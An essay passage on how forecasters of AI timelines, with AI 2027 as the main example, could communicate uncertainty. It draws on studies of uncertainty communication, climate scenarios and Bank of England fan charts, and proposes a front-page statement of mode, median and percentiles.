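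In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues published the scenarios that will replace the old set in the next round of climate modeling. They dropped the extreme pathway because its emissions "have become implausible", partly owing to cheaper renewable energy. Hausfather, Peters and Forster report in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the American president then announced that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. But a scenario that explores a high-end risk is not wrong just because the risk later falls.

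According to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, the new highest scenario has lower emissions than the old one, but warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because the climate itself is uncertain.

Newspapers similarly treated the AI Futures Project's later dates as if the group had withdrawn a confident prediction. Climate modelers partly guard against this misreading by publishing several scenarios together. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains that they use a handful to span a wide range of plausible outcomes. Even so, the public focused on the most alarming scenario in the old set. Publishing several scenarios helps only if each comes with a clear statement of how likely its author thinks it is.

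### What experiments show about readers

Forecasters may leave out a range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some participants read a plain figure about a subject such as unemployment or migration. Others saw the same figure with a numerical range or a remark that it could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

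These were estimates of present facts, and readers may react differently to a forecast of something that has never happened. Still, the result favors ranges over general caveats. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo summed up his view in November 2025 as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Adding dates for a 10% and a 90% chance would have told readers far more and probably reduced their trust in him only slightly.

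Giving probabilities may also help a forecaster keep her readers after an error. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) ran three experiments in which participants managed a road maintenance company and decided whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only a forecast of the overnight low, while others also saw a measure of its uncertainty, such as the chance of freezing.

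Participants who saw the uncertainty made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, people who saw only a single temperature became reluctant to act on it, and showing the uncertainty reduced this reluctance. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but combining it with probabilities gave the best results.

A title such as *AI 2027* resembles the single-temperature forecast. A reader who knows that the authors gave only a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 has less reason to stop listening to them in 2028. The experiments are only indirect evidence for this, because participants made many decisions and saw how each turned out, while readers of a timeline get one forecast and may wait years to learn whether it was right. The result on advice is another reason to publish a planning date together with the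 probabilities behind it.

Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, surveyed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports, in which "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. They generally interpreted such phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numerical range next to the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

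In the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the Superhuman AI Researcher "will likely arrive" in 2027, which one reader could take as 55% and another as 90%. The headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development and sounds more certain than the 35–65% chance they gave to TED-AI before 2028.

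Numbers can mislead too. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed about 4,000 Americans either the leading candidate's expected share of the vote in a hypothetical election or that candidate's chance of winning. These numbers can look very different for the same race. If a candidate is expected to get 52% of the vote and such estimates are typically off by two points, the chance of winning is about 84%. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain about the result, and some confused it with the share of the vote.

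In a second experiment, participants played a game in which voting cost them money. Their voting rate fell by roughly three percentage points for each 20 points that one side's chance of winning moved away from even. Differences in expected vote share had no detectable effect.

A reader could similarly misread "50% by 2030" as meaning that AI will be able to do half of all jobs by then. A forecaster can prevent this by stating both outcomes, for example "an even chance that it exists by the end of 2030 and an even chance that it does not". The voting game also suggests that giving very high probabilities is risky, since people who think an outcome is settled may stop trying to influence it.

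Every event added to a story makes the whole story less likely, but can make it seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated this with 115 people attending an international conference on forecasting. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a subsequent suspension of US-Soviet relations.

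The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension of relations alone, yet professional forecasters rated it more than three times as likely. The invasion gave them a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

A detailed AI scenario affects readers in the same way. If it contains ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 11%. Readers who find each event believable may therefore greatly overestimate the probability of the whole scenario and of its date. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledged on the front page that being concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures", which is true but does not indicate how small the chance of that future is.

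Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggests that using counts instead of percentages reduces this error. They asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure was higher in 65% of answers, which is impossible. When the questions asked how many out of 100 men, only 25% made the mistake. A forecaster can similarly write that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027 in 23 out of 100 futures, and that very few of those 23 look much like her scenario.

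### Fan charts and scenarios together

The Bank of England has long published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, in which shaded bands spread out around a central path to show the range of likely outcomes. To draw one, its rate-setting committee judged the most likely value of inflation, how uncertain that value was, and whether inflation was more likely to be above or below it. The center of the chart was therefore a mode, and the shading showed readers that other outcomes were possible.

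In his 2024 review, Ben Bernanke advised the bank to drop the charts and publish alternative scenarios. According to Coroneo, he thought the charts had "weak" conceptual foundations, gave readers little information that the bank could not convey more directly, and attracted little public attention. Scenarios would help people understand the reasons for the bank's decisions and how it planned to respond to particular risks.

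Coroneo agrees that it is fair to ask how far the charts depended on judgment, but argues that the bank needs both scenarios and distributions. A scenario shows what a particular risk would do, while a distribution shows how likely the different outcomes are, which matters most when the risks lean to one side. Someone also has to choose the scenarios and may leave out important ones, but publishing more scenarios makes the message harder to follow. Coroneo also warns that financial markets might pay more attention to the alternative scenarios than to the central forecast.

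Coroneo's argument applies especially to AI timelines, because their long late tail makes them strongly skewed. The public also responded to *AI 2027* much as she fears it will respond to the bank, paying attention to the scenario and ignoring the distribution behind it. But Bernanke's complaint about public attention is a warning too, because *AI 2027* did publish distributions alongside the scenario, in a supplement that few readers opened. A graph is worth including for people who will study it, but everyone else needs the main numbers in a sentence or two next to the title.

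### A statement for the front page

The statement below, which uses invented numbers, would take up a small part of a scenario's front page. The model produced a distribution with a mode of 2027 and a median at the end of 2030, and the forecasters then shifted it later.

| Item | What the front page could say |
|---|---|
| Summary | We set this story in 2028, our most likely year, but we think there is a 75% chance that the milestone comes later or never. |
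| Milestone | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. |
| Date of forecast | January 15, 2026. We will link any later forecast here. |
| Assumption | No government or company deliberately slows AI development. |
| Most likely year (mode) | 2028, with a 15% chance. |
| Median | End of 2031. We think the milestone is as likely to come after this date, or never, as before it. |
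| 10th and 90th percentiles | 10% chance by the end of 2027 and 90% chance by the end of 2055. |
| Model output | Most likely year 2027, median end of 2030, 10th percentile early 2027, 90th percentile end of 2050. |
| Override and reason | We moved the median one year later because the model has no term for a shortage of training data. |
| The story | One example of how this could happen. Of 100 futures, the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 in about 25, and very few of those would closely resemble the story. |

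The summary comes first and gives both the year in the story and the chance of a later date in one sentence, because reporters may copy only one. If the title contains a year, the summary should explain it, especially when the year comes from a plan, as in *AI 2040*.

Stating the model's output separately lets readers see how much of the date is judgment. It would also have prevented some of the confusion of early 2026, when newspapers compared a mode with a median-parameter date. A median-parameter date does not belong in the statement because readers could confuse it with the median.

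A scenario that depends on several milestones needs a separate row of dates for each, because a forecaster may override a model in opposite directions for different milestones, as Lifland did. According to AI Futures Project, his January 2026 median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier than his model's, but his median for Automated Coder was later. Someone who knew only about the Automated Coder override would have thought his forecasts were later than his model's overall. If several authors disagree, each should have a row, because readers can't tell from a range such as 35–65% whether one author is unusually confident or the whole group is unsure.

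Even after Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note about the mode in November 2025, the *AI 2027* front page did not give the median year, a 10th or 90th percentile, or the reasons for the overrides. They had already published their medians and most of the other numbers in the supplements, so a fuller statement would have taken little extra work.
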